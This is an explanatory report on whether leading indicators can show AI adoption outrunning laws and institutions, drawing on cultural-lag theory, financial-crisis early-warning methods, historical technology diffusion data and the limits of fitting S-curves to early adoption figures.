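# Leading indicators that AI is spreading faster than institutions adapt

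## What a leading indicator is and what gap it would measure

A leading indicator is a measure that changes reliably before some outcome does, and the interval between its signal and that outcome is its lead time. Central banks, for example, look for leading indicators of banking crises. Forecasters who study artificial intelligence (AI) would like one for the point at which people and firms use AI in ways that laws, employers, schools and safety practices have not caught up with. Two bodies of work bear on whether such a measure can exist. Sociologists and legal scholars have argued for a century that institutions lag behind technology. Economists who study financial crises have worked out how to tell a warning from noise, though a fair number of the indicators they have studied have proved disappointing.

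### The terms

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of people, firms or countries over time. It often follows an S-curve, starting slowly, accelerating, then levelling off at a ceiling that may be well below the whole population. The adoption rate is the share of a defined population that reports or shows use of the technology in a stated period. A survey that asks workers whether they have ever tried a chatbot measures something different from one that asks firms whether they used AI in production in the last fortnight, so comparing one survey's figure for this year with the other's for next year would not show how much adoption has grown.

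Adoption measures how many people use a technology. Intensity of use measures how much they use it, for example the share of their work hours in which it assists. An organisation is dependent on the technology when it cannot do an important task at normal quality without it. An organisation with lower adoption can be more dependent. Suppose every employee at one accounting firm drafts emails with AI, and the firm would lose an afternoon's work if the service vanished. At another firm, only three of the fifty employees use AI, but they run the monthly payroll through it and nobody remembers the old procedure.

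Institutional adaptation means changes in laws, standards, workplace rules, training, insurance and public services in response to a technology. The adaptation gap is the use that takes place before the matching rule or practice is in force. An adoption curve alone therefore cannot show a gap, however steep it is. Adoption in hospitals could rise from 10% to 60% in two years without a gap if a safety standard already applied, while a rise from 1% to 4% with no standard would create one. A researcher needs a separate dated series for the rules. Because a legislature can pass a law years before anyone has to obey it, regulatory lag runs from a stated level of use, or a first documented harm, to the date a binding rule applies. Diffusion and adaptation also affect each other. A ban can slow diffusion, or merely make users less willing to report their use in surveys, and a clear rule on liability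 can speed diffusion by reassuring cautious buyers.

### Where the question comes from

The American sociologist William Ogburn set out the idea of "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). An innovation in one part of a culture, usually science or technology, creates a need for adjustment in another part, and the lag is the time the adjustment takes. Ogburn already distinguished diffusion from adaptation; the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Ogburn's Theory* lists the stages of his account as invention, accumulation, diffusion and adjustment. To prove a lag, he thought, a researcher had to date the change in material conditions, date the later change in law or custom, and show that people fared worse in the interval than before or after it. His fullest attempt concerned compensation for industrial accidents. The idea was popular from the 1920s through the 1950s, according to *Theoretical inertia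 in American sociology*, a study of its reception, although critics attacked it as subjective. This criticism has some merit, because although the year of a statute is easy to check, whether people fared worse without it is a judgement, and a researcher who expects a lag will tend to find one. Ogburn had compared parts of a culture with each other. In 1970 the writer Alvin Toffler instead compared the pace of change with the limited pace at which people can respond, according to the encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag*.

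David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, nobody can foresee its social consequences, so nobody knows what to control. By the time the bad consequences show, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. Many who accept the dilemma conclude that governments should step in early, and their critics reply that this means regulating harms nobody has yet seen. At best, a leading indicator could show how quickly the period when changes are still easy is ending. It would not help anyone foresee the harms, because an adoption curve contains no information about which ones will follow.

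Legal scholars call their version the pacing problem. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, collected essays from a project on it at Arizona State University. Andrew Askland's introduction explains that regulators write privacy rules for an information technology as it exists at one moment, and when the technology changes, the newer practices fall outside the wording. He thinks this matters because courts and legislatures cannot apply principles well to facts they have misunderstood. Peter French's foreword predicts that the lag, if society lets it increase, will grow exponentially until people see law and ethics as antiques. A claim about exponential growth needs a series of measured lags to support it, and French offers none. Larry Downes, whose *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) contrasts exponential technical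 change with incremental legal change, mostly welcomed the gap.

### Why the speed of diffusion matters

Take a rule that comes into force ten years after a technology reaches 10% of its ceiling, and let the technology follow a logistic curve, the simplest mathematical S-curve. On such a curve the odds of adoption (the share of the ceiling already reached, divided by the share still to come) multiply by a constant factor each year. Going from 10% to 90% takes the odds from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold rise. If that takes D years, then t years after the 10% mark

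share of ceiling = 1 / (1 + 9 × 81^(−t/D))

Now put t = 10 and try two values of D, 27.5 years and 7.2 years, both drawn from the spread of earlier technologies.

| | Slow diffusion | Fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | 27.5 | 7.2 |
| Share of the ceiling when the rule arrives | 35% | 98% |
| Use before the rule, in years of use at the full ceiling | 2.1 | 6.3 |
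| Delay that would leave the share at 35% | 10 years | 2.6 years |
| Time from 2% to 10% of the ceiling | 10.6 years | 2.8 years |

In the slow case, most eventual users have not yet adopted the technology when the rule arrives. In the fast case, nearly all of them have, and three times as much use has accumulated over the same ten-year delay. This cumulative use, the area under the adoption curve between the 10% mark and the rule, measures the adaptation gap. To regulate the fast technology at 35% adoption, the legislature would have to act in 2.6 years.

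In the bottom row, an alarm that goes off at 2% of the ceiling gives more than a decade's notice of the 10% mark when diffusion is slow, and under three years when it is fast. Faster diffusion therefore gives a legislature less notice and less time in which a rule would still be early.

These calculations are easy because they treat the ceiling as known and the ten-year delay as fixed. While a technology is still spreading, nobody knows its ceiling, so nobody knows when it has reached 10% of it. And legislators might well act faster when a technology spreads faster.

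### How economists test a warning

Research on currency crises, in which a currency's value or a country's foreign reserves collapse, offers a method that can be applied to other subjects. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, proposed watching a set of economic series, each with a threshold. A series that passes its threshold signals that a crisis may come within 24 months. Every month in the historical record then belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether the series gave a signal and whether a crisis followed within 24 months.

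| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A (good signal) | B (false alarm) |
| No signal | C (missed warning) | D (correct silence) |

The noise-to-signal ratio compares how often the indicator cries wolf with how often it gives a proper warning:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] ÷ [A / (A + C)]

The noise-to-signal ratio is the share of quiet months with a false alarm divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a good signal. At a ratio of 1, alarms are as common in quiet times as before crises and carry no information. Above 1, a crisis is less likely than usual after a signal. Kaminsky and her co-authors chose the threshold for each series that gave the lowest ratio. *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) repeated the exercise on 23 countries from 1970 to April 1995. The best indicator was the deviation of the real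 exchange rate from its trend, with a ratio of 0.25, while growth in bank deposits had a ratio of 1.63. Only eight of the fifteen original candidates had ratios below 1.

As an invented example, suppose a researcher uses growth in paid AI accounts to predict whether a use that no rule yet covers will cause a documented harm within the next year. Of the 100 country-quarters tracked, 20 precede such a harm and 80 do not. The indicator signals in 12 of the 20 and 16 of the 80, so A = 12, B = 16, C = 8 and D = 64. The ratio is (16/80) ÷ (12/20), or 0.2 ÷ 0.6, which is 0.33. That would be better than all but one of the fifteen currency indicators. Yet 16 of the 28 signals would be false alarms, and only 12 of the 28, or 43%, would precede a harm, compared with 20% of all quarters.

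The problem is worse when harms are rare. If only 5 quarters in 100 preceded a harm, alarms from the same indicator, with the same noise-to-signal ratio, would be right about 14% of the time. The odds of the event after an alarm equal the odds before it divided by that ratio, so an alarm about a rare event can be unreliable even when the ratio is very good.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes early warning indicators (EWIs) for banking crises. Its stricter thresholds would have caught at least two-thirds of past crises, but BIS cautions that this does not mean there is a two-thirds chance of a crisis once an indicator passes the threshold. In its sample, that chance is around 50%, according to *What do EWIs tell us?* (2018).

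All of these scores are inflated because they come from the same data that set the thresholds. A hindcast is a harder test, in which the method must forecast past events using only the data available before them. Berg and Pattillo tested how well a forecaster using the models that existed in late 1996 would have predicted the Asian currency crises of 1997. Two of the three models gave no useful forecasts. The third was the one Kaminsky and her co-authors had begun, with its separate signals now combined into a single probability of crisis. With an alarm set at a probability of 25%, it gave warning in 31 of the 122 observations that preceded a crisis, and 52 of its 83 alarms, or 63%, were false. Crises followed 37% of the alarms and 24% of the observations with no alarm. That is better than guessing, and the formula above gives a ratio of about 0.6, but a finance minister could reasonably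 ignore such a weak signal.

Leading indicators are also hard to test when there have been few events to predict. The BIS's *Evaluating EWIs* (2018) gives a worked example for the United Kingdom using the credit-to-GDP gap, the amount by which credit, relative to the size of the economy, exceeds its long-run trend. A threshold of 9 percentage points gives a signal before both British crises in the sample, in 1991 and 2007, along with some false alarms. If the threshold is raised above 11.5, the warning for 2007 disappears and the hit rate drops from 100% to 50%, since no value in between is possible with only two crises. The BIS deals with this by pooling records from dozens of countries over several decades. Pooling would help less with an AI indicator, because the history is short and most countries have lived through it at about the same time.

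### Questions for every candidate

The record in finance suggests five things to ask of any proposed sign that AI use is outrunning institutions.

1. Does someone measure it consistently? The population, the wording and the period have to stay the same, and the figures have to be right at the time. Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart (2000), in *Assessing Financial Vulnerability*, describe how Thailand's commitments in the forward exchange market, and South Korea's lending of its reserves to commercial banks, made both countries' official reserves look healthier than they were before the Asian crisis. A company's own figures for AI use could mislead in the same way.

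2. Does it move first, and early enough to be of use? Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann (2018), in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, look for signals up to twelve quarters ahead, so that policy has time to work, and want the signal to hold steady as the crisis approaches. Property prices do badly on steadiness because they tend to slow or fall shortly beforehand. The best indicator can also depend on how much notice the user needs: Drehmann and Juselius (2013), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, found the credit-to-GDP gap best at longer horizons and the burden of debt payments best at shorter ones. Popularity is no evidence of a lead. Investors watched credit ratings closely, and Goldstein and colleagues found almost no downgrades of the worst-hit Asian countries in the eighteen months before the crisis.

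3. How often does it raise false alarms? Nobody can count them without a precise definition of the event. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, identified more currency crises simply by setting the bar at 2.5 standard deviations above the mean of an index of market pressure, where earlier authors had used 3. "Institutions have failed to adapt" is much vaguer than a currency crisis, and a forecaster has to turn it into something with a date. Some false alarms are also not quite false. An alarm that comes five or six years early counts as an error even if the crisis arrives. Berg and Pattillo add that a published warning may stop working because governments react to it, and a legislature that heeded an AI alarm and closed the gap would leave a false alarm in the data.

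4. Did anyone fix the threshold in advance? *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises* blames many past failures on researchers who chose their indicators after the event to explain a particular crisis, such as the Asian one. The temptation is greater with AI, where there are many series and few events to fit them to. Some series will always fit.

5. Is there a historical analogue? Electricity, the internet and mobile phones have long diffusion records, so where an AI measure has a counterpart in them, such as household connections or subscriptions, a researcher can run a hindcast. Credit measures owe part of their standing to this sort of evidence, since the BIS can point to similar variables that have had predictive power since at least the 1870s. Even so, it warns that structural breaks, such as a change in regulation, may weaken them. A measure with no counterpart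 before AI, such as the volume of text that models process, can only build a record from here on.

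## How electricity, the internet and mobile phones spread

Hardly anyone surveyed the users of steamships, telephones and electric power when these technologies were new. The surviving records are national statistics on shipping tonnage, telephone lines or kilowatt-hours, which in some countries go back to the early nineteenth century. Economists have used them to estimate how long a technology takes to reach a country, how heavily the country then uses it, and how fast use approaches its maximum. These measures often give different results, so a claim that AI is spreading faster than electricity did needs to specify which measure it uses.

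### Arrival and intensity

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. Few records give the year in which a technology first reached a country, so they inferred it from the shape of the growth curve. In their model, a country that has just acquired a technology gains a lot from each further version of it, and use grows quickly. Later versions add less, and growth settles to a steady trend. Leaving out the terms for national income, the equation in later work of this kind is roughly

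ln(use) = a + b × t + c × ln(t − T − D)

Here t is the calendar year, T is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, the number of years between the invention and the technology's arrival in a country. The last term adds c / (t − T − D) to the growth rate, so it adds five times as much ten years after arrival as fifty years after. If a country's use is still climbing steeply long after growth elsewhere has flattened, the technology must have arrived there late.

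A draft of the same paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), gives merchant shipping as an example. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788. The curves imply that steam and motor ships reached the American fleet in 1813, Argentina's in 1868, Japan's in 1901 and Nigeria's in 1959. Lags vary so much that the average is not very informative. Over all technologies, the mean lag was 47 years, the median 35 and the standard deviation 39. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers (PCs) and the internet took less than 15 years.

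On average, a technology invented ten years later took 4.3 fewer years to arrive. This rate was almost the same before and after 1950, so the speed-up began long before digital technology could have caused it. Comin and Hobijn remark that the trend cannot last forever, and it may already have ended. Later estimates found that the internet, which they date to 1983, took 6 or 7 years on average to arrive. If lags had kept shrinking by 4.3 years per decade from there, they would have reached zero for technologies invented around 2000. The method also fails quite often. In the draft, 394 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs gave an arrival date more than ten years before the invention, and Comin and Hobijn discarded them.

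Countries that have adopted a technology can differ widely in how much they use it. One may have a single telephone exchange in its capital, and another a line in every home. In the equation, heavier use raises a, which lifts the whole curve, while later arrival shifts the curve to the right. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, used this difference to measure arrival and intensity of use separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They found that over two hundred years poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrived but fell further behind in how heavily they used them. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones, after allowing for income.

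In an earlier version, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), Indonesia's adoption curve for steam and motor ships runs 131 years behind Britain's, while Vietnam's curve for computers runs only 11 years behind the American one. But the gap in intensity of use is larger for computers. After adjusting for the delay, Britain used about two and a half times as much shipping relative to its income as Indonesia, and the United States used about five times as many computers relative to its income as Vietnam. According to Comin and Mestieri, changes in how late technologies arrive and how intensively they are used together account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000.

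A technology's early arrival is therefore weak evidence of heavy use later. AI in American workplaces has so far followed the same pattern. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), AI is used by at least a fifth of workers in more than 80% of occupations, but by at least half in only 40%.

In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended the analysis to 31 technologies, adding mobile networks, wind and solar power, and electric cars. They estimate an average lag of 41 years. The table gives some of their estimates, with intensity converted from logarithms to percentages.

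| Technology | Invention date | Average lag (years) | Intensity of use in developing economies (advanced economies = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 43% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

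Two of the long lags depend on the choice of start date. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, and electric cars from a prototype that General Motors displayed in 1973. Hardly anybody could have bought either at the time. Counting from the first product that an ordinary buyer could afford would give much shorter lags.

The strong 4G figure for poorer countries is based on how many people live within range of a signal, including those who own no phone. Since the model scales use by national income, a poor country with a large population will score well as soon as its masts cover most people. Fink and colleagues describe the result as leapfrogging, meaning that these countries skipped fixed telephone lines and went straight to mobile networks. For mobile phones themselves and for the internet, the gap is still more than half. The finding that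 lags shrank by 5.7% with each later year of invention after 1990, against 0.9% before, also calls for caution, because the only inventions after 1990 in the data are 2G, 3G and 4G, and a 4G operator could often put its equipment on masts already built for earlier networks.

### Electricity in the factory

Economists most often compare AI to the electrification of American factories, because it shows how long a technology can be in use before it changes much. Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. According to Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories in 1899. The share was roughly a quarter a decade later, passed half around 1920 and reached 78% in 1929.

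A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned an iron shaft running the length of the building. Leather belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. The whole system turned even when only one machine was in use, and a fault in it could stop every machine. Because long shafts wasted power, owners kept machines close to the engine, often by building several storeys. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts. Others later gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. In the final arrangement, which engineers called unit drive, every machine had its own motor.

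Unit drive brought the largest gains, and most of them came from changes in how factories were laid out and run rather than from cheaper power. Once the drive shafts were gone, a manager could arrange the machines in the order of the work, spread them over a single storey with a lighter roof, and stop one without stopping the rest. These changes usually required a new building, and an owner whose steam plant still had years of life in it had little reason to pay for one.

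The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that this is why productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s, about forty years after the Pearl Street power station opened. He attributed about half of that decade's acceleration in productivity growth to electric motors. When David was writing, people were asking why computers had not yet raised productivity, and he answered that the gains would take time. The argument is a good one, but it can be made for any technology with disappointing early results, including one that never raises productivity.

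In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain the delay in productivity gains as a measurement problem. A firm that adopts a broadly useful technology spends heavily on new procedures, training and software. National accounts record the labour and money used but miss much of what they create, so measured productivity is too low. Later, when the firm benefits from that hidden investment, measured productivity is too high. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises like a letter J. After they corrected for the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software, their estimate of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level.

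A count of factories with electricity would have been a limited early sign of dependence, because it would have counted a mill with one motor on its old shafts the same as a mill rebuilt around unit drive. In a power cut, the first might have been running again quite soon if it had kept its steam engine, but the second could not have run at all. Electricity's share of motive power was a better measure, and a count of factories using unit drive would have been better still. The equivalent for AI would be a count of firms that have redesigned a process around it, which is much harder to collect than a count of subscriptions.

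### Homes, computers and phones

American homes took up electricity somewhat faster than factories reorganised around it, though very unevenly. According to the Census Bureau's historical statistics, 35% of homes had electric service in 1920 and 68% in 1930. In 1930, 85% of homes off the farm had it, compared with 10% of farmhouses, which power companies found expensive to reach. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, uses a chart of American household technologies to show that electricity took about four decades to go from nothing to 70% of households, and the telephone about six.

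Epoch AI fitted trend lines to the chart and found that the time a technology took to reach 70% of households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 years in 2000, while the time to reach 10% did not fall. If that is right, adoption has sped up only between 10% and 70%, and the slow beginning, when a government would have the most room to prepare, is about as long as it ever was. The evidence is thin, though, because Epoch AI used only technologies that reached 70% in the data, which end in 2005. The fit therefore leaves out the internet and every product that stalled before then.

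Computers and the internet have better records because the Census Bureau began asking about computers in 1984. About 20% of working-age American adults used a PC that year, and 70% did in 2003. The UN's International Telecommunication Union puts American internet use at about 20% in 1997, 60% in 2002 and 90% in 2021. Smartphones spread faster than PCs. In Pew Research Center surveys, 35% of American adults owned one in 2011 and 81% did in 2019. By 2011 most adults already had a mobile phone and a network contract, and people replace phones every few years, so the typical buyer was upgrading a phone they were about to replace anyway.

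### Which technologies spread fastest

Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, tested such explanations on the Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) dataset, which has 5,990 national series for 130 technologies. They fitted a logistic curve to each series and kept the 1,750 that gave a good fit. The steepness of the curve, k, gives the growth duration from 10% to 90% of the ceiling:

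growth duration = ln(81) / k

The median k is 0.16, which corresponds to a duration of 27.5 years. For the oldest technology in the data, which reached the market in 1743, k is 0.10 and the duration is 44 years. For the newest technology, which dates from 2011, k is 0.61 and the duration is 7.2 years. These durations are not comparable with Comin and Hobijn's adoption lags, which run from invention to arrival and so end before most of the growth in adoption.

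Small, cheap, short-lived, simple and standardised technologies spread faster in the HATCH dataset. So did products that needed no fuel or other feedstock, and products that did something new rather than having to replace an older product. Technologies that individuals buy spread faster than those that firms buy, but this seems to be an effect of size. When Greene and colleagues compared technologies of similar unit cost, those bought by individuals spread more slowly.

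By these standards a chatbot should spread quickly, since it is cheap, runs on devices people already own and works the same way for everyone. An insurer that rebuilds its claims department around AI needs a complicated, custom-made system, and HATCH gives no reason to expect such systems to spread quickly. The light bulb and the factory redesigned around electricity differed in a similar way.

These traits have limited predictive value. Greene and colleagues tested combinations of technology traits, country traits and both, and none explained more than 32% of the variation in speed. The scatter around the trend is also wider for recent technologies, which are the most relevant comparisons for AI. Country traits were the weakest predictors. State capacity, a measure of how effectively a government can act, explained about 2% of the variation on its own, and research spending had no significant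 effect.

HATCH covers technologies with public adoption records, and people tend to keep records of things that succeed, a bias Greene and colleagues acknowledge. Their results describe how fast a technology spreads if it does spread, not the chance that one with a promising start will stall at 5% of the population. Excluding series that a logistic curve fits badly probably makes adoption look even more regular than it was. The analysis also covers policies only through broad national traits, so it cannot show how much a subsidy or a ban would have changed the speed of adoption.

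### Generative AI at the same age

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared generative AI with the PC and the internet. They surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024, where possible copying the wording of the Census Bureau's computer questions from the 1980s. They then lined the technologies up by years since the first mass-market product, which they took to be the IBM PC (August 1981), the opening of the internet to commercial traffic (April 1995) and ChatGPT (November 2022).

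Generative AI had reached 39.6% of working-age adults after two years, compared with about 20% for the internet after two years and about 20% for the PC after three. The lead over the PC came almost entirely from use outside work. Among employed people, 26.5% used AI for their jobs after two years, and 25% used a computer for theirs after three. Outside work, the figures were 34% for AI and 5% for computers. The survey questions differ slightly, since the older one asked about computers "at home" and the newer one about AI use anywhere outside the job, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Cost is a better explanation, because PCs were expensive in 1984 while ChatGPT had a free version.

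The survey is fairly reliable. When Bick and colleagues asked another online panel the same questions in December 2024, they got 40.7% overall and 27.1% for work. Their estimate that 29% of adults had used ChatGPT is also close to the 27% Pew found earlier in the year with a sample drawn from postal addresses.

The estimates for 2024 were later revised upward. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* puts adoption at 45% of adults in late 2024, up from about 40% in the draft. The draft described AI as spreading at work as fast as the PC did, while the published abstract says it spread faster. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), the survey's running series in the St. Louis Fed's database, now shows 33.3% of employed adults using AI for work in the third quarter of 2024 and 31.0% in the fourth. The revision is several times larger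 than the one-and-a-half-point margin between AI and the PC in the draft, so a gap that small is weak evidence of which spread faster.

AI's lead over the PC in overall use is much more certain. The Census Bureau's first computer survey came three years and two months after the IBM PC went on sale. ChatGPT had been out for that long in January 2026, and FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) puts AI use at 57.9% of working-age adults in that quarter, nearly three times the PC's 20%.

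The choice of start dates can change the result for adoption at work. Bick and colleagues note that three popular computers, including the Apple II, were on sale by 1977. Epoch AI considers dating generative AI from the language model GPT-3, which came out two years before ChatGPT. The comparison below uses the draft's shares, 25% for the PC in 1984 and 26.5% for AI in 2024.

| Start dates | Age of the PC in 1984 | Age of AI in 2024 | Quicker at work |
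|---|---|---|---|
| IBM PC (1981) and ChatGPT (2022) | 3 years | 2 years | AI |
| Apple II (1977) and ChatGPT (2022) | 7 years | 2 years | AI, by a wide margin |
| IBM PC (1981) and GPT-3 (2020) | 3 years | 4 years | PC, or about level on the revised figures |
| Apple II (1977) and GPT-3 (2020) | 7 years | 4 years | AI |

AI spread faster in most rows, and the one exception uses a late start date for the PC and an early one for AI. Epoch AI argues that earlier language models were too poor to count, which is reasonable. But the "first mass-market product" is a problematic starting point for any technology, because nobody can identify it until it has sold to a mass market. The IBM PC was given that label partly because it was the first computer to sell more than a million units. Counting from take-off will always make adoption look fast, and it leaves out the years before that point, when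 a forecaster would not have known whether the technology would take off. Bick and colleagues also say they chose the dates partly from ChatGPT's answers.

Historical curves for electricity and telephones count households, where one connection serves everyone, while AI surveys usually count people. If one person in a four-person household uses a chatbot, household adoption is 100% but individual adoption is 25%. Comparing the share of people who use AI with the share of households that had electricity would therefore understate how far AI has spread, if it biases the comparison at all.

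Counting firms, by contrast, makes AI use look lower. The Census Bureau's business survey put AI use at 5.4% of firms in February 2024, while more than a quarter of workers told Bick and colleagues later that year that they used it for their jobs. Part of the difference comes from the survey's wording. Until November 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), the Census Bureau asked firms only about using AI in "producing goods or services", so a firm whose staff used it for emails could truthfully answer no. Firm size also contributes, because firms with fewer than 50 employees are 95% of all firms but have 26.6% of the jobs. The trade outlet TechInformed, reporting on a Federal Reserve note, gives an adoption rate of 18% when each firm counts once and 78% when firms are weighted by their number of employees.

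The rest of the gap may matter most for institutions, because some employees use tools their employer has never approved. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, the founder of the file-storage company Box, who says the same thing happened with Box in the early 2010s. Staff who disliked their company's software signed up for Box in a web browser, largely unseen by the IT department for perhaps the first couple of years. In such cases employees adopt a tool before their institution adapts to it, and a survey that asks only employers will tend to miss this.

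## How well early adoption curves predict later adoption

An S-curve is easy to fit once a technology has finished spreading, but a forecaster who wants early warning has only the first part of the curve and must guess the rest. Marketing researchers have studied this problem for decades because companies need sales forecasts for new products, and most of their results are discouraging.

### The logistic and Bass curves

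In the logistic model, a technology spreads faster the more people already use it, and more slowly the closer it gets to its ceiling:

growth per year = k × y × (1 − y/L)

Here y is the share of the population that uses the technology, L is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate at the very start, when the bracket is close to 1 and adoption grows almost exponentially. Solving the equation gives the curve itself:

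y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

The date t0 is the inflection point, when growth is fastest and begins to slow. On a logistic curve, adoption at t0 is always half its ceiling.

Frank Bass published the other standard model in 1969 and used it to forecast sales of colour televisions. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, write it as

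new adopters per year = p × (m − Y) + q × (Y/m) × (m − Y)

where Y is the number of people who have adopted so far and m is the ceiling, the number who eventually will. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the chance that someone who has not yet adopted will do so this year regardless of what others do. The coefficient of imitation, q, determines how much that chance rises as others adopt. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.15, the baseline values in *Too Human to Model* (2025), a person's chance of adopting is 1% a year at launch, 2.5% when a tenth of the market has adopted and 8.5% when half has. If the time steps are years, growth peaks after about 17 years.

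If p is zero, the Bass curve becomes a logistic curve with k = q, and somebody must already be using the technology for it to start. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted the Bass model to home solar installations from June 2016 onward and found a p consistent with zero, so the two models described the data equally well. The names of the coefficients, innovation for p and imitation for q, are interpretations, because the Bass formula fits any process in which the chance of adopting rises linearly with the number of users. Falling prices or a growing supply of compatible apps could produce that pattern, so a high q for chatbots would not prove that people copy their colleagues.

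### Why the fitted ceiling is unreliable

In earlier studies, the estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last observation, wherever the data stopped. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations and tracked how the estimates changed as they added later data. On average, when observed adoption rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, q fell by about 10% and p rose by about 15%.

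The estimates might have drifted because the model was wrong, for example because the population was growing and raising the true ceiling. So Van den Bulte and Lilien also generated artificial data from the Bass model itself, and the estimates drifted by about as much. The bias was larger when the data were noisier, there were fewer data points, or the last observation was further below the ceiling. They found that in conditions typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling can be 20% too low and the imitation parameter q 30% too high. A true ceiling of 75% of workers could be estimated as 60%, and the forecaster would expect adoption to rise steeply and stop early. A standard correction would not be safe, because Bemmaor and Lee (2002) found in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* that the estimates can also drift in the opposite direction,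 depending on how skewed the true curve is.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why early data contain little information about the ceiling. In the logistic formula, the ceiling L affects growth only through the factor 1 − y/L, where y is the share of people using the technology. When 5% of people use it, this factor is 0.95 if the ceiling is 100% and 0.90 if the ceiling is 50%. Growth therefore differs by only about 5%, which survey noise would easily hide and a slightly different growth constant k would cancel. After the inflection point, the data become more informative about the ceiling and less informative about k. Modellers of passenger cars describe the same difficulty in *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017). They need data from beyond the inflection point to determine the speed of diffusion, but forecasts are most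 useful before it.

Sandberg and colleagues simulated 500 sets of five noisy points from the rising part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and estimated the ceiling from each set. The average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate, k, as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied its true value, so knowing the growth rate from another source helps. But the test was quite favourable to the method, because it assumed beforehand that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, a range centred on the right answer.

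Suppose adoption is not logistic but grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, and only then slows. Curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are then identical until the lowest one begins to slow, so even perfect data from before that point could not distinguish them. A similar problem can arise when the first adopters differ from everyone else. In a simulated epidemic with two groups, containing 10% and 90% of the population, two quite different sets of assumptions gave the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverged sharply. If programmers and office staff take up AI first, their adoption curve may contain very little information about adoption by nurses or builders.

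Real forecasts have failed in the same way. Analysts have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production since the geologist M. King Hubbert placed it between 1985 and 2000, but production has kept rising. A paper published in July 2020 used a logistic model to predict 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. Sandberg and colleagues note that there had been at least ten times as many by September 2021.

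The internet is a closer analogue for AI. Modis (2005), in *The end of the internet rush*, fitted growth curves when 68% of Americans, 45% of Europeans and 8% of people elsewhere were online. He concluded that the boom years were over and that significant growth in the rest of the world was a couple of decades away. By 2013, according to Neokosmidis (2015), 29.9% of people in developing countries were using the internet. Modis's 8% also covered rich countries such as Japan, so use in developing countries probably rose by more than these figures suggest. His forecast did better for the United States, where growth slowed.

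### Two ceilings for AI at work

In the survey by Bick and colleagues, as published by FRED, the share of employed American adults who used generative AI for work rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, 1.75 years later. A logistic curve has three parameters, so two data points determine it only if the forecaster assumes a value for one parameter. The table uses an assumed ceiling, L, and the odds of adoption, y / (L − y), where y is the share of adopters. The logarithm of these odds rises by k each year.

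| | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Odds, third quarter of 2024 | 33.27 / 26.73 = 1.2447 | 33.27 / 66.73 = 0.4986 |
| Odds, second quarter of 2026 | 45.20 / 14.80 = 3.0541 | 45.20 / 54.80 = 0.8248 |
| k per year | ln(3.0541 / 1.2447) / 1.75 = 0.513 | ln(0.8248 / 0.4986) / 1.75 = 0.288 |
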